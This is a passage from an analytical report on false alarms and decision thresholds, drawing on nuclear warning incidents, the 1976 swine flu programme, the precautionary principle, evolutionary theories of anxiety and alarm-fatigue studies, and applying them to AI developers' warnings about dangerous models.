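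Petrov's job was to alert the Soviet leadership, not to launch anything, but passing on a false warning could still have brought a launch closer because the leaders would have had only minutes to check it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) adds that the siren and flashing red screen, meant to get the operator's attention, can also make people too ready to trust the machine. If the attack had been real, Petrov's scepticism would have left the leaders even less time to check the warning.

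A nuclear warning system can still reasonably sound often. US Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American system after two false alerts in June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that the sensors had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up many harmless events. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. Only four incidents led to the next level, a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference, which would have included the president.

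Small protective steps came early in this process. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip made a display at Strategic Air Command show incoming missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that in less than two minutes the command told bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, a step it took even when it knew the data were ambiguous. No bomber took off. Hart and Goldwater call this prudent because the aircraft would have had very little time to escape a real attack. A single warning system can therefore have a low threshold for starting engines and an extremely high one for launching missiles.

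Starting engines was also risky, because the other side might have seen it. When journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers could mistake an American alert for preparation to attack and go on alert themselves, a defence official would not rule it out. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the false alerts could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. The fact that none of them led to war is therefore limited evidence that the safeguards were adequate.

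Most responses to AI warnings are less dangerous than a missile launch, since adding biological weapons safeguards to a harmless model doesn't cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Attacking a rival country's data centres in response to a warning about its AI would be closer to a missile launch, and a government would need something like the near-certainty that a launch requires.

### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

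In early 1976 a new flu virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. In March President Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole US population. Sencer and Millar (2006) report in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that it had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks.

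The pandemic never came, but doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, among people who had been vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, give a rate of one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with less than one per million among everyone else. By mid-December the Center for Disease Control (CDC) knew of 107 cases, including six deaths, and officials halted the programme.

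According to Hansen and Tickner, the federal health department spent over $100 million on the vaccination programme, states and cities spent about $24 million, and the roughly 4,100 lawsuits that followed probably cost about another $100 million. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of such a loss, then by the formula a total cost of about $224 million would have been worthwhile at a 3% chance of a pandemic like 1957's or a 6% chance of one like 1968's. But the programme reached only about a fifth of the population. If it would have prevented only a fifth of the loss, those figures rise to 16% and 29%.

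This rough calculation may undervalue the programme, because more people would have wanted the vaccine if the flu had appeared. Counting only deaths gives a very different answer. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans. Suppose the vaccine would have prevented a fifth of the deaths in a similar pandemic. Even if it caused all six reported deaths, the expected number of lives saved would have matched the number lost at a pandemic probability of about 0.1%.

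Officials never said how likely they thought a pandemic was. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg report in the National Academies' *Reflections* that the officials were proud of refusing to put a number on it. One expert described the logic of the CDC's advisory committee to Neustadt and Fineberg as a table with four cells, much like the one at the start of this report. The only avoidable harm in the table was a pandemic without a vaccination programme, and a programme without a pandemic counted as no harm at all. That sets C to zero, so any chance of danger, however small, justifies the response.

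Neustadt and Fineberg also criticise officials for treating two decisions as one. Manufacturers had to start making vaccine quickly, because they needed a supply of fertilised eggs, but nobody had to decide in March to vaccinate the whole population. One committee member suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. David Sencer, the CDC's director, thought distributing it would then take too long. Leading sceptics in the states later claimed they could have planned and finished the vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak.

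Sencer and Millar, who both worked on the programme, still thought 30 years later that it was better to overreact when lives were at stake. They add that if the virus had been spreading, its danger would have far outweighed the small risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Their argument is a fair defence of making the vaccine, but a weaker one of injecting 45 million people while the virus showed no sign of spreading, since waiting to vaccinate would have kept much of the benefit and avoided most of the harm.

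### Sunstein and Price on precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should act against a possible serious harm before scientists have settled whether it is real. According to an article from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, the principle usually also shifts the burden of proof onto those who want to do the potentially harmful thing.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution against one risk often creates another. Banning a technology can be dangerous if people then use something worse or go without a benefit that would have saved lives. A principle that forbids every action that might cause serious harm would also forbid many precautions, so it would give no guidance. Sunstein thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. He still supports precautions against some catastrophes, provided that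 people take the downsides of those precautions into account.

A dispute over cured meat in the late 1970s shows the problem and one solution. Hansen and Tickner write that scientists found that nitrites, which prevent botulism in bacon and ham, could form chemicals that cause cancer. Banning nitrites would have reduced the risk of cancer but increased the risk of botulism. Regulators instead required less nitrite, along with an additive that stops the harmful chemicals from forming. Nitrite residues eventually fell to a fifth of their earlier level, with no loss of protection against botulism.

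The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price thinks the editors needed an exceptionally strong case to set the concern aside, because leading scientists shared it and wrongly dismissing them could be disastrous.

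Sunstein and Price disagree less than their slogans suggest. Price sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously. Studying a danger and planning for it usually take few resources, so a small probability is enough to justify them. Banning a technology can mean giving up large benefits, so it needs a higher probability. People go wrong when they use the argument for the low bar to defend a burdensome response without weighing its downsides. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on criminal courts, which accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

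### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Price suggests one in ten million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the human species. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 expected deaths. A response that removed the risk completely would be justified if it caused fewer than 800 deaths. So the risk could justify a lot of testing, but not delaying a medical advance that would save thousands of lives.

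Including future generations in the calculation changes the answer. If extinction would also prevent 10,000 times as many future lives as there are people today, the expected loss rises from 800 lives to about eight million. The same tiny probability would then justify almost any restriction, and if we assumed even more future lives, a smaller probability would be enough. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens an astronomically large harm if you refuse. However implausible the threat is, the stranger can always name a harm big enough to make handing over the wallet look like the better bet.

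One reply is to ignore any probability below a cut-off, but this can work only if the cut-off applies to the whole policy. Otherwise, people can get around it by dividing a risk into small pieces. Suppose the cut-off is one in 10,000 and a company releases 1,000 models, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster. Each release falls below the cut-off, yet the chance of at least one disaster is about 1%.

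A better reply applies the same reasoning to the response. Restricting AI might also lead to a catastrophe, for instance by delaying a defence against a pandemic or putting a reckless developer in the lead. If nobody has evidence about which of two tiny probabilities is larger, the size of the stakes favours neither course. The benefit of a response also depends on how likely it is to work. If it has only a 1% chance of preventing the disaster, the 800 lives in Price's case become eight.

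Nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion risk from a new technology, so a warning that depends on such a number is largely guesswork. But confidently ruling out a risk at that level would take just as much knowledge. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed put the actual risk at about one in 100 launches. Someone who mistook the managers' target for the actual risk could have dismissed the engineers' warnings as worry about a tiny probability.

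Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking officials what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead. The stranger in Pascal's mugging has no good answer, but a developer who warns about an AI model can often name such evidence, for example a laboratory trial in which novices do no better with the model than without it.

### How often precaution turns out to be needless

Critics of the precautionary principle often say that it leads governments to regulate harmless things. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested this claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They found 88 alleged cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts. A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later science showed, with at least "high confidence" (67%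 or more), that the risk did not exist. To decide, they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national reviews, and then at individual studies.

Only four of the 88 cases met the definition: the swine flu programme, a US requirement to put warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the reluctance of US regulators to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. The researchers judged the risk real in about a third of the cases and the science unsettled in another third. The rest were mostly alarms that led to no regulation, cases where critics had considered only part of the risk, and cases where reducing one risk would have increased another. In their later chapter, Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced.

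The study's count of false positives supports a narrower conclusion. In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Cox (2007) argues that the study often classified a risk as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as causes. Criteria like these could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the study found so few false positives.

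The definition also favours precaution. An unsettled case does not count against regulators, even if they have restricted something harmless for decades. The study leaves out cases where reducing one risk increases another, which worry Sunstein most. It also leaves out alarms that led to no regulation, though some of these did harm. After a small 1998 study suggested a link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, but the case does not count because governments kept recommending the vaccine.

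Four false positives out of 88 cases is not a false-alarm rate, which would be the share of harmless activities that governments regulated. Nor is it the share of regulations that proved needless, because the sample contains only cases that critics had already complained about, most of them from a handful of publications. Such a sample should contain a disproportionate number of false positives, so the low count is somewhat reassuring, but it misses any that nobody noticed. Among the cases that the researchers classified as either real risks or false positives, roughly one in eight was a false positive.

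## Why does evolved anxiety produce so many false alarms?

Launching missiles in response to a false alarm is ruinous, but an animal loses very little by running from a noise in the grass. Randolph Nesse argues that this is why so much anxiety turns out to be needless. If a defence does little harm and protects against something terrible, an efficient version of it will go off many times for every real danger. Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, since people tolerate an alarm that burnt toast can set off if it almost never misses a fire.

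### The lion in the grass

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, describes an animal that hears a noise a lion might have made. Running away uses 100 calories, while staying put when there is a lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. An animal whose fear is working properly will therefore run from noises with just over a 1% chance of being a lion, and about 99 in 100 of those alarms will be false.

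The 99% is an upper limit, because some noises have much more than a 1% chance of coming from a lion. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), Nesse calculates the share of all flights that would be needless under various conditions, shown in the first three rows of the table. The fourth row shows the effect of improving the animal's senses, with the share of harmless cues calculated from the earlier cut-off formula.

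| Cost of a miss, relative to fleeing | Cues that come from real danger | d′ | Harmless cues that cause flight | Flights that are needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 50% | 2 | 58% | 37% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 2 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 2 | 91% | 89% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 4 | 21% | 65% |

On the web page *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls not believing these calculations at first. He also calls the gain from better senses small, but the last two rows suggest it is larger. Most flights are still needless when d′ is 4, but the animal makes less than a quarter as many of them.

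Nesse found no measurements of how well animals' senses separate danger from noise. The figures therefore show what an efficient defence could look like, and no one has checked them against the behaviour of a particular species.

Nesse expects the body to hold back rather than overreact when too much of a defence is more dangerous than too little. A moderate fever helps the body fight infection, but a very high one can cause seizures, and severe diarrhoea can kill through loss of fluid.

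### Panic attacks and their treatment

In Nesse's account, a panic attack is the body's emergency escape response going off when there is nothing to escape from. The response seems well suited to escaping a predator, but few people now meet predators, so the vast majority of panic attacks are false alarms. By the smoke detector principle, an occasional panic attack doesn't mean that the response is faulty.

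Panic disorder, in which panic attacks keep coming back, needs a further explanation. An attack by a predator is evidence that more may follow, so it makes sense for it to lower a wild animal's threshold for fleeing. Nesse suggests that a false alarm has the same effect on people. They react as though they had really met a predator, become easier to frighten and have more panic attacks. Some stay at home for weeks, and when they go out, the slightest sign of danger can set off another attack. A drug that blocks the attacks may therefore let the threshold rise again as well as relieve the symptoms.

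The principle helps explain why doctors can often block a defence safely. Many coughs, fevers and bouts of anxiety are unnecessary or stronger than they need to be. But blocking a defence can sometimes cause serious harm, as when a patient who takes too much cough suppressant after surgery develops pneumonia. Marks and Nesse (1994) thought a drug that abolished all defensive anxiety could do harm as well as good, and they raised the possibility that too little anxiety could be a disorder. Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, cite some evidence for this from studies in which people who were not prone to anxiety survived less well than people with average levels, partly because more of them died in accidents as young adults.

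Anxious people need not put up with their anxiety just because false alarms are an evolved response. A "normal" false alarm is one that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce on average, which is no guide to how much suffering it is worth today. We also can't use the principle to show that a particular patient's threshold is in the right place. Nesse warns doctors not to withhold treatment out of commitment to a simplified version of the theory.

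### Error management theory

In *Error Management Theory*, Haselton and Buss (2000) extend the argument from bodily defences to human judgment. They argue that if one kind of error repeatedly did more harm than the other over evolutionary time, selection should have favoured a bias toward the less harmful error, even if people then made more errors in total.

Haselton and Nettle, in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), expect people to be too fearful about some things and too hopeful about others, depending on which error used to do more harm. They imagine an animal that sees an object that is either a snake or a stick, where one object in ten is a snake. If the animal loses one unit by moving away needlessly and 50 by failing to notice a snake, it should move away even when the object looks more than five times as typical of a stick as of a snake. If it loses only one or two units by missing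 a snake, it should lean toward seeing a stick.

The first experiments on the theory were about courtship. Haselton and Buss predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest, because an ancestral man lost more by missing a chance to mate than by making an unwelcome advance. They also predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment, because an ancestral woman lost more by trusting a man who then left her than by doubting one who would have stayed.

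In the second of two experiments, 289 students imagined that someone they had dated a few times did 15 things, such as holding hands or paying a compliment. They rated, on a scale from −3 to +3, how likely each act was to mean that the person wanted each of two things, sex and a committed relationship. They also rated what they would want if they did the same things.

| | Rating by the other sex | Self-rating |
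|---|---|---|
| Women's interest in sex | 1.02 | 0.13 |
| Men's interest in commitment | 1.21 | 1.65 |
| Women's interest in commitment | 1.65 | 1.60 |

The first two rows show the predicted biases, and the third shows no significant difference. But nobody can measure intentions directly, and women may understate their own interest in sex, so Haselton and Buss also had women rate other women, using different questions. Men's average rating was 0.12, women's rating of other women was −0.34 and women's rating of themselves was −1.69. Men's rating was the highest, but the gap between it and women's self-ratings was almost four times as large as the gap between it and women's ratings of other women.

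The theory also implies that men should not overestimate their own sisters' sexual interest, because there is no mating opportunity to miss. Men did rate their sisters much lower (−1.03) than other women (0.02). But women also rated their brothers much lower than other men (−0.50 versus 1.37), which Haselton and Buss had not predicted. Perhaps people don't like to think of their siblings in sexual terms.

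### Do people hear danger as closer than it is?

Researchers can use approaching sounds to test how people respond to a physical threat. John Neuhoff, a psychologist at the College of Wooster, asked people to press a button when a sound seemed to reach them. According to Live Science's *Sounds Scare Scrawny People More Easily*, about 98% of them pressed early, by 130 milliseconds on average, even after ten practice runs in which researchers told them when they were too early. The resulting paper, *Strength and Physical Fitness Predict the Perception of Looming Sounds* (2012), reports that less fit people left a larger safety margin. Error management theory would predict this, since a weaker person needs more time to get out of the way. The study had only 50 participants, though, according to Discover's *Scrawny?*.

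A more direct test went against the theory. Merz, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *No error on the side of safety*, played 30 students tones that grew louder, as if something were approaching, or quieter, as if it were moving away. A quarter of a second after each tone ended, another tone played, and the students judged whether it was as loud as the end of the first. If people hear approaching objects as closer than they are, they should remember the approaching tones as ending louder than they did.

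Instead, the students tended to match the rising tones to a quieter sound. Errors were scored from −1 to +1, with positive scores for errors in the predicted direction. The average was −0.27 for rising tones and −0.29 for falling ones. It was about −0.50 for the loudest rising tones, which should have seemed closest and most threatening. A second experiment used more complex tones and corrected for people's general tendency to misjudge loudness. It also found no shift toward safety for rising tones.

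The two sets of results may be compatible. Merz and colleagues tested how loud a sound seemed, and Neuhoff tested when people acted. Someone could hear an approaching sound accurately and still press early as a precaution. But other experiments have found that rising tones seem to change more than equivalent falling ones, which looks like a distortion in what people hear, so it is still unclear whether the bias is in hearing or in the decision to act.

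### Cautious action without a distorted belief

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that the theory's supporters often confuse cautious behaviour with distorted belief. Suppose a man will approach a woman in a bar if he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that she is interested, and he knows that 2% of women are. He will approach every woman he meets, and 98% will turn him down. His beliefs are accurate, even though he may look overconfident. Similarly, people may cough too often even if their bodies judge the chance of infection accurately, because coughing does less harm than disease.

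Haselton and Nettle define a belief as behaving or reasoning as if something were true, which invites this confusion. By that definition, an animal that runs from a 1% chance of a lion "believes" there is a lion. McKay and Efferson show mathematically that at least three mental changes could make someone more cautious. The person could raise their estimate of how likely the danger is, of how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm, or of how likely it is that one error really is worse than the other. An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which of these has happened.

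An animal that exaggerates the danger can also count the harm of a miss twice. Suppose the animal in the lion example treats a 0.1% chance of a lion as a 1% chance, and then applies the usual 1% threshold. It will use 100 calories to avoid an expected loss of 10. An animal with accurate beliefs and the same threshold would stay where it was and do better.

Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of error* (2013), reply that animals may be unable to form accurate beliefs. An animal rarely has good information about how common a danger is or how bad each kind of error would be, and combining the two takes effort and can go wrong. A built-in tendency to exaggerate danger might be faster or use less energy. It might also be easier to evolve, because selection makes small improvements to what already exists and can stop before it reaches the best design.

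McKay and Efferson accept that a distorted belief can be beneficial if something prevents an accurate one, but add that the theory still needs to explain what the obstacle is. Whatever the explanation for animals, an AI developer has less excuse for a distorted belief about danger, because it can write down its best estimate, choose a cautious threshold separately and let other people check both.

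### When more danger should mean fewer alarms

According to the standard rule, the best threshold is lower where danger is more common. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) show in *The erroneous signals of detection theory* that the reverse can be true for an animal that has to make the same choice repeatedly.

In Trimmer and colleagues' model, an animal uses one unit of energy in every period and gains two if it looks for food. It dies if it runs out of energy, or if it looks for food while a predator is near. It can breed once it has stored ten units. In each period it receives an uncertain sign of danger and chooses whether to look for food or flee. When they raised the chance of a predator from 5% to 20%, the best threshold for fleeing went up, so the animal should ignore some signs that it should flee from in a safer place.

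Fleeing only postpones the risk, because the animal will be hungrier in the next period and a predator will be just as likely to appear. Where predators are rare, the animal can run from a faint noise and still have plenty of safe chances to eat later. Where they are common, it would starve if it ran every time. A jumpy animal may therefore be one that lives somewhere safe. In one experiment that Trimmer and colleagues cite, cichlid fish used to a high level of risk reacted less strongly to alarm cues than fish used to a low level, although the wider evidence is mixed.

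The standard rule still holds if the danger will probably pass soon, since waiting is then worthwhile. It also holds if fleeing doesn't leave the animal less prepared for the next encounter. If the animal can also die of causes it can't control, such as disease, the best threshold first falls and then rises as predators become more common.

A similar problem could arise for an AI developer that pauses whenever a test looks worrying. If each pause uses up money or part of its lead over less careful rivals, and the same danger remains afterward, frequent pauses could leave the developer in a weaker position. Pausing makes much more sense when the developer uses the time to make the model safer.

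### How avoidance keeps a false alarm alive

Meacham and Bergstrom think the smoke detector principle explains why everyone has some needless anxiety, but not why a minority has far too much. Their explanation is that people who avoid a supposed danger never find out that it is harmless.

They illustrate this with a fox that comes across one burrow after another. Each holds either a rabbit, worth one unit to the fox, or a badger, worth minus one. In a good environment a quarter of the burrows hold badgers, and in a bad one three-quarters do. The fox doesn't know which environment it is in. It starts out thinking both are equally likely and can learn more only by digging.

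Meacham and Bergstrom calculated the best strategy, given that each dig provides information as well as food. With these numbers, the fox should stop digging for good once it has met two more badgers than rabbits. In a good environment, a fox has a one-in-three chance of ever having met one more badger than rabbits, and so a one-in-nine chance of ever having met two more. After 20 burrows, 11.1% of the foxes in good environments wrongly believed they were probably in a bad one. Only 0.2% of the foxes in bad environments made the opposite mistake, because an over-optimistic fox keeps digging and soon meets more badgers.

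No fox in the model reasons incorrectly. A more optimistic rule would help some of the unlucky foxes but lower the average payoff. Meacham and Bergstrom compare the unlucky foxes to people who decide after a few early failures that they cannot sing, and so never discover that their voices are fine.

Ball and Gunaydin (2022), in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, explain that avoidance maintains anxiety disorders by keeping patients from confronting their mistaken beliefs about threats. *The road not taken*, a study of how people form impressions from experience, found that trying to avoid bad outcomes interfered with learning, though it did not use frightening stimuli. According to Nesse, the main treatment for phobias is long exposure to the feared thing, which gives patients the experience they missed by avoiding it. Exposure works reliably when it lasts from many minutes to hours, but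 not when it is brief.

A threshold can also be out of date because the danger has passed. In *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders*, Patten (2018) simulated people who set their threshold for a depressive response based on how often they had experienced severe events. This usually served them well, but those who experienced four severe events early and none later were left with a low threshold and many false alarms.

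A developer that permanently withholds a harmless model is like a fox that has stopped digging, because the developer may never learn that the model was harmless. The mistake of releasing a dangerous model is more likely to be discovered, so over time more of the uncorrected mistakes could be overcautious ones. However, the fox model assumes that badgers injure foxes but do not kill them. If one badger could kill every fox, digging would be a terrible way to learn, and the foxes would need a safer one, such as listening at the entrance. For an AI developer, that could mean a laboratory trial or a release to a small group of trusted users.

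### How animals treat unreliable callers

Many species live in groups and warn one another, so a listener has to decide how much to trust the caller. Johnson and colleagues describe a model by the biologist Haven Wiley in which listeners may evolve to be gullible, responding to almost any call, or fastidious, responding to very few. Which habit evolves depends on how harmful it is to respond to a false alarm and how harmful it is to ignore a real one. If listeners become fastidious, callers may evolve exaggerated signals to get a response.

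Some animals learn to ignore a particular caller's false alarms about one kind of threat while still responding to other warnings. In the 1980s the primatologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth repeatedly played recordings of one vervet monkey warning of a rival group when there was none. Other members of its group stopped responding to that monkey's warnings about rivals, even when it used a different call with a similar meaning. They still responded when another monkey gave the call. After hearing false leopard alarms from one monkey, they also still responded to its eagle alarms.

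### What carries over to AI warnings

The smoke detector principle applies only to responses with minor downsides, so it supports an extra test of an AI model more readily than a lasting restriction on research. Even minor downsides can add up. Nesse gives the example of towns that ban parking next to fire hydrants, although the chance that firefighters will need a given hydrant on a given day is less than one in 100,000. The lost parking may be worth so much that towns would be safer if they installed meters and gave the money to the fire department. Similarly, a filter that wrongly blocks AI users' questions may do little harm to each user but a lot across millions of people.

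Natural selection tuned animals' thresholds for fleeing over countless encounters with predators, because animals that fled too rarely were killed and those that fled too often left fewer offspring. AI developers have had no comparable process to tune their thresholds. They have tested only a few generations of models and have rarely learned for certain which alarms were false. Selection also could not have tuned a defence against a disaster that happens once and kills everyone, because it works only if some animals survive a mistake. That animals evolved to raise many false alarms is therefore not evidence that AI developers should. The case for doing so has to rest on the probability of danger and the harm that false alarms and missed warnings would each cause.

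Evolved fear may even be too weak for a new danger. Haselton and Nettle point out that people learn to fear snakes and spiders on less evidence than they need to fear electrical outlets, guns and cars, which are now much more dangerous. Johnson and colleagues warn that biases suited to the evolutionary past can cause harm in the modern world. Our ancestors faced nothing closely resembling AI. People might overreact to it because it seems like a hostile stranger, or underreact because a computer program doesn't look or sound like a predator.

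An animal's alarm also leads straight to action, whereas a developer or researcher often has to persuade a government, a rival company or the public. Those listeners may discount a source that has been wrong before, as the vervets did. If they respond only to dramatic claims, people with a warning will be tempted to exaggerate. McKay and Efferson's distinction therefore matters more for institutions than for animals. Listeners have different things to lose and need to apply their own thresholds for acting, which they can't do properly if someone has already inflated the probability to be cautious. A developer can say that the chance of danger is 2% and that it is adding safeguards anyway.

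The evolved human tendency to over-detect danger is a reason to give less weight to someone's sense of alarm about AI, but not to ignore it. Suppose an anxious expert and a calmer one both warn about 90% of dangerous models, but the anxious expert also warns about 45% of safe models and the calmer one about 9%. If 1% of models are dangerous, a warning from the anxious expert raises the probability that a model is dangerous to about 2%, and a warning from the calmer expert raises it to about 9%. Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's sense of alarm keeps its full weight. If a trial finds that novices complete more of a dangerous laboratory task with a model than without it, the researchers' worry doesn't weaken that result.

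## Do people stop responding after repeated false alarms?

The best thresholds calculated earlier hold only if people respond properly to every alarm. An alarm that has often been wrong may get a slow response or none, as happened to the vervet monkey that kept warning about absent rivals. Researchers call this alarm fatigue, or the cry-wolf effect when false alarms are the cause. The evidence for it is good in some settings but weak or even contrary in others.

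### Alarms that people cannot check

In a 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments in which volunteers expected an electric shock and then learned that it would not come. At the next threat of a shock, they showed weaker physical signs of fear. But people who feel less fear may still act on a warning, just as someone who feels calm about a fire alarm may still leave the building.

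In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect* (Bliss, 1993), 138 students worked on a computer task while alarms interrupted them, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to nearly all or nearly none of the alarms. Response rates also depended modestly on how urgent the alarm was and how hard the main task was.

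If all the alarms look alike, matching (responding to the same share of alarms as are true) is a poor strategy. Suppose 30% of alarms are true, and ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one. Someone who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If ignoring a true alarm is much worse than responding to a false one, it is best to respond to every alarm, and someone who matches will ignore 70% of the true ones.

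Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments in which a total of 256 students played operators at a chemical plant. An alarm system checked about six containers a minute and showed a green or a red light for each. It caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were faulty. The students learned this share during a practice round, and they did mental arithmetic throughout. They earned two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one.

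In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. Of the 21 students for whom 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, 16 responded to nearly all of them. Of the 35 for whom half or fewer were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

The students who ignored nearly every alarm may have been acting sensibly rather than out of fatigue or carelessness. The scoring treated missing a true alarm and responding to a false one as equally bad, so if fewer than half of the alarms were true, ignoring them all was the best strategy, and it left more time for arithmetic. If a miss had been ten times as bad as responding to a false alarm, responding would have been worthwhile even when only 10% of the alarms were true. A low response rate is therefore a problem only if people are ignoring alarms they have good reason to act on.

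### Alarms that people can check

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. Checking the image took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do any arithmetic. Ignoring alarms almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of the alarms were true, the students checked most of them and made the right decision for 98% of the alarms. When 70% were true, they made the right decision for only 82%, because they more often trusted an alarm without checking.

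Checking the alarms took up the students' time. In the three groups with the fewest true alarms, they completed an average of 61 arithmetic problems, compared with 75 in the first experiment. They also worried more about misses than the points justified. Many students acted on most alarms without checking when 90% were true, accepting a 10% chance of being wrong, but almost nobody accepted the same chance of wrongly ignoring an alarm when 10% were true.

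A study of cybersecurity alerts also found that people worked harder when more of the alerts were false. Typically, more than 90% of the alerts that human analysts receive from software monitoring a computer network for intruders are false. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), volunteers at a US university each judged 50 alerts about accounts that seemed to have logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Half of the alerts were false for one group of 25 people, and 43 of the 50 were false for another group of 26. Nobody told the volunteers how reliable the alerts were or whether their answers were correct.

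The median volunteer caught 83% of the real threats in the first group and 86% in the second. The second group took about 40% longer. Only 33% of the alerts they passed on for investigation were real, compared with 80% for the first group, mostly because there were so few real ones to find. Even if they had judged each alert exactly as well as the first group, only about 39% of the alerts they passed on would have been real.

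The experiment doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect. The mean hit rate, unlike the median, was lower in the second group (69% compared with 78%). The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real decline. Each session also lasted less than an hour, while a working analyst may see false alerts for years. The paper cites an earlier experiment on fraudulent emails in which people did miss more threats, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

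### Compliance and reliance

People can depend on an alarm system in two ways. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it is silent. A nurse complies with a patient monitor by running to the patient when it beeps, and relies on it by leaving the room when it is quiet. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer proposed that false alarms reduce compliance while misses reduce reliance.

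The chemical plant experiments mostly fit this idea. In the first, as long as green lights were right at least 86% of the time, every student left them alone, however many of the red lights were false. In the group where most green lights were wrong, two of the ten students treated nearly all of them as alarms. When students could check the lights, a few misses were enough to make them rely less on the green ones. They checked almost none of the green lights when 98% were right, but about 40% when 93% were right.

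However, Manzey and colleagues did not design the experiments to separate the two effects. Making faults rarer both lowered the share of alarms that were true and made silence more trustworthy. Manzey and colleagues also cite other studies in which false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance.

A system that errs toward false alarms may still help people do their jobs. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested alerts with four false alarms for every miss and found that they improved people's accuracy and their performance on another task. They conclude that higher false-alarm rates can be justified because systems prone to misses seem to harm performance. If people can't trust that no alarm means no danger, they have to keep watching for the danger themselves.

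Too much reliance is also dangerous. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a paper on collision warnings in cars, describes a simulator study in which drivers whose system gave false alarms were less affected when it missed a hazard than drivers whose system had been perfect, because they had learned to ignore it. Other simulator studies have had conflicting results on whether drivers respond less when more of the warnings are false.

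### Hospital monitors

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood oxygen or blood pressure leaves a set range. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) cites up to 152 alarms a day for each child outside intensive care, of which as few as 1% matter.

Many needless alarms report the patient's condition accurately. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 40 children and their 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*). On the general ward, 39% of the alarms about a child's condition were accurate, but only 1% called for treatment or a second opinion. In intensive care, 76% were accurate and 13% called for action. An accurate alarm about a briefly fast heartbeat counts as false if the monitor is meant to detect children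 who need help, rather than any fast heartbeat.

Bonafide and colleagues then timed how long nurses took to come in or look through the window when a potentially serious alarm sounded with no staff in the room. They compared this response time with the number of needless alarms for the same child in the previous two hours.

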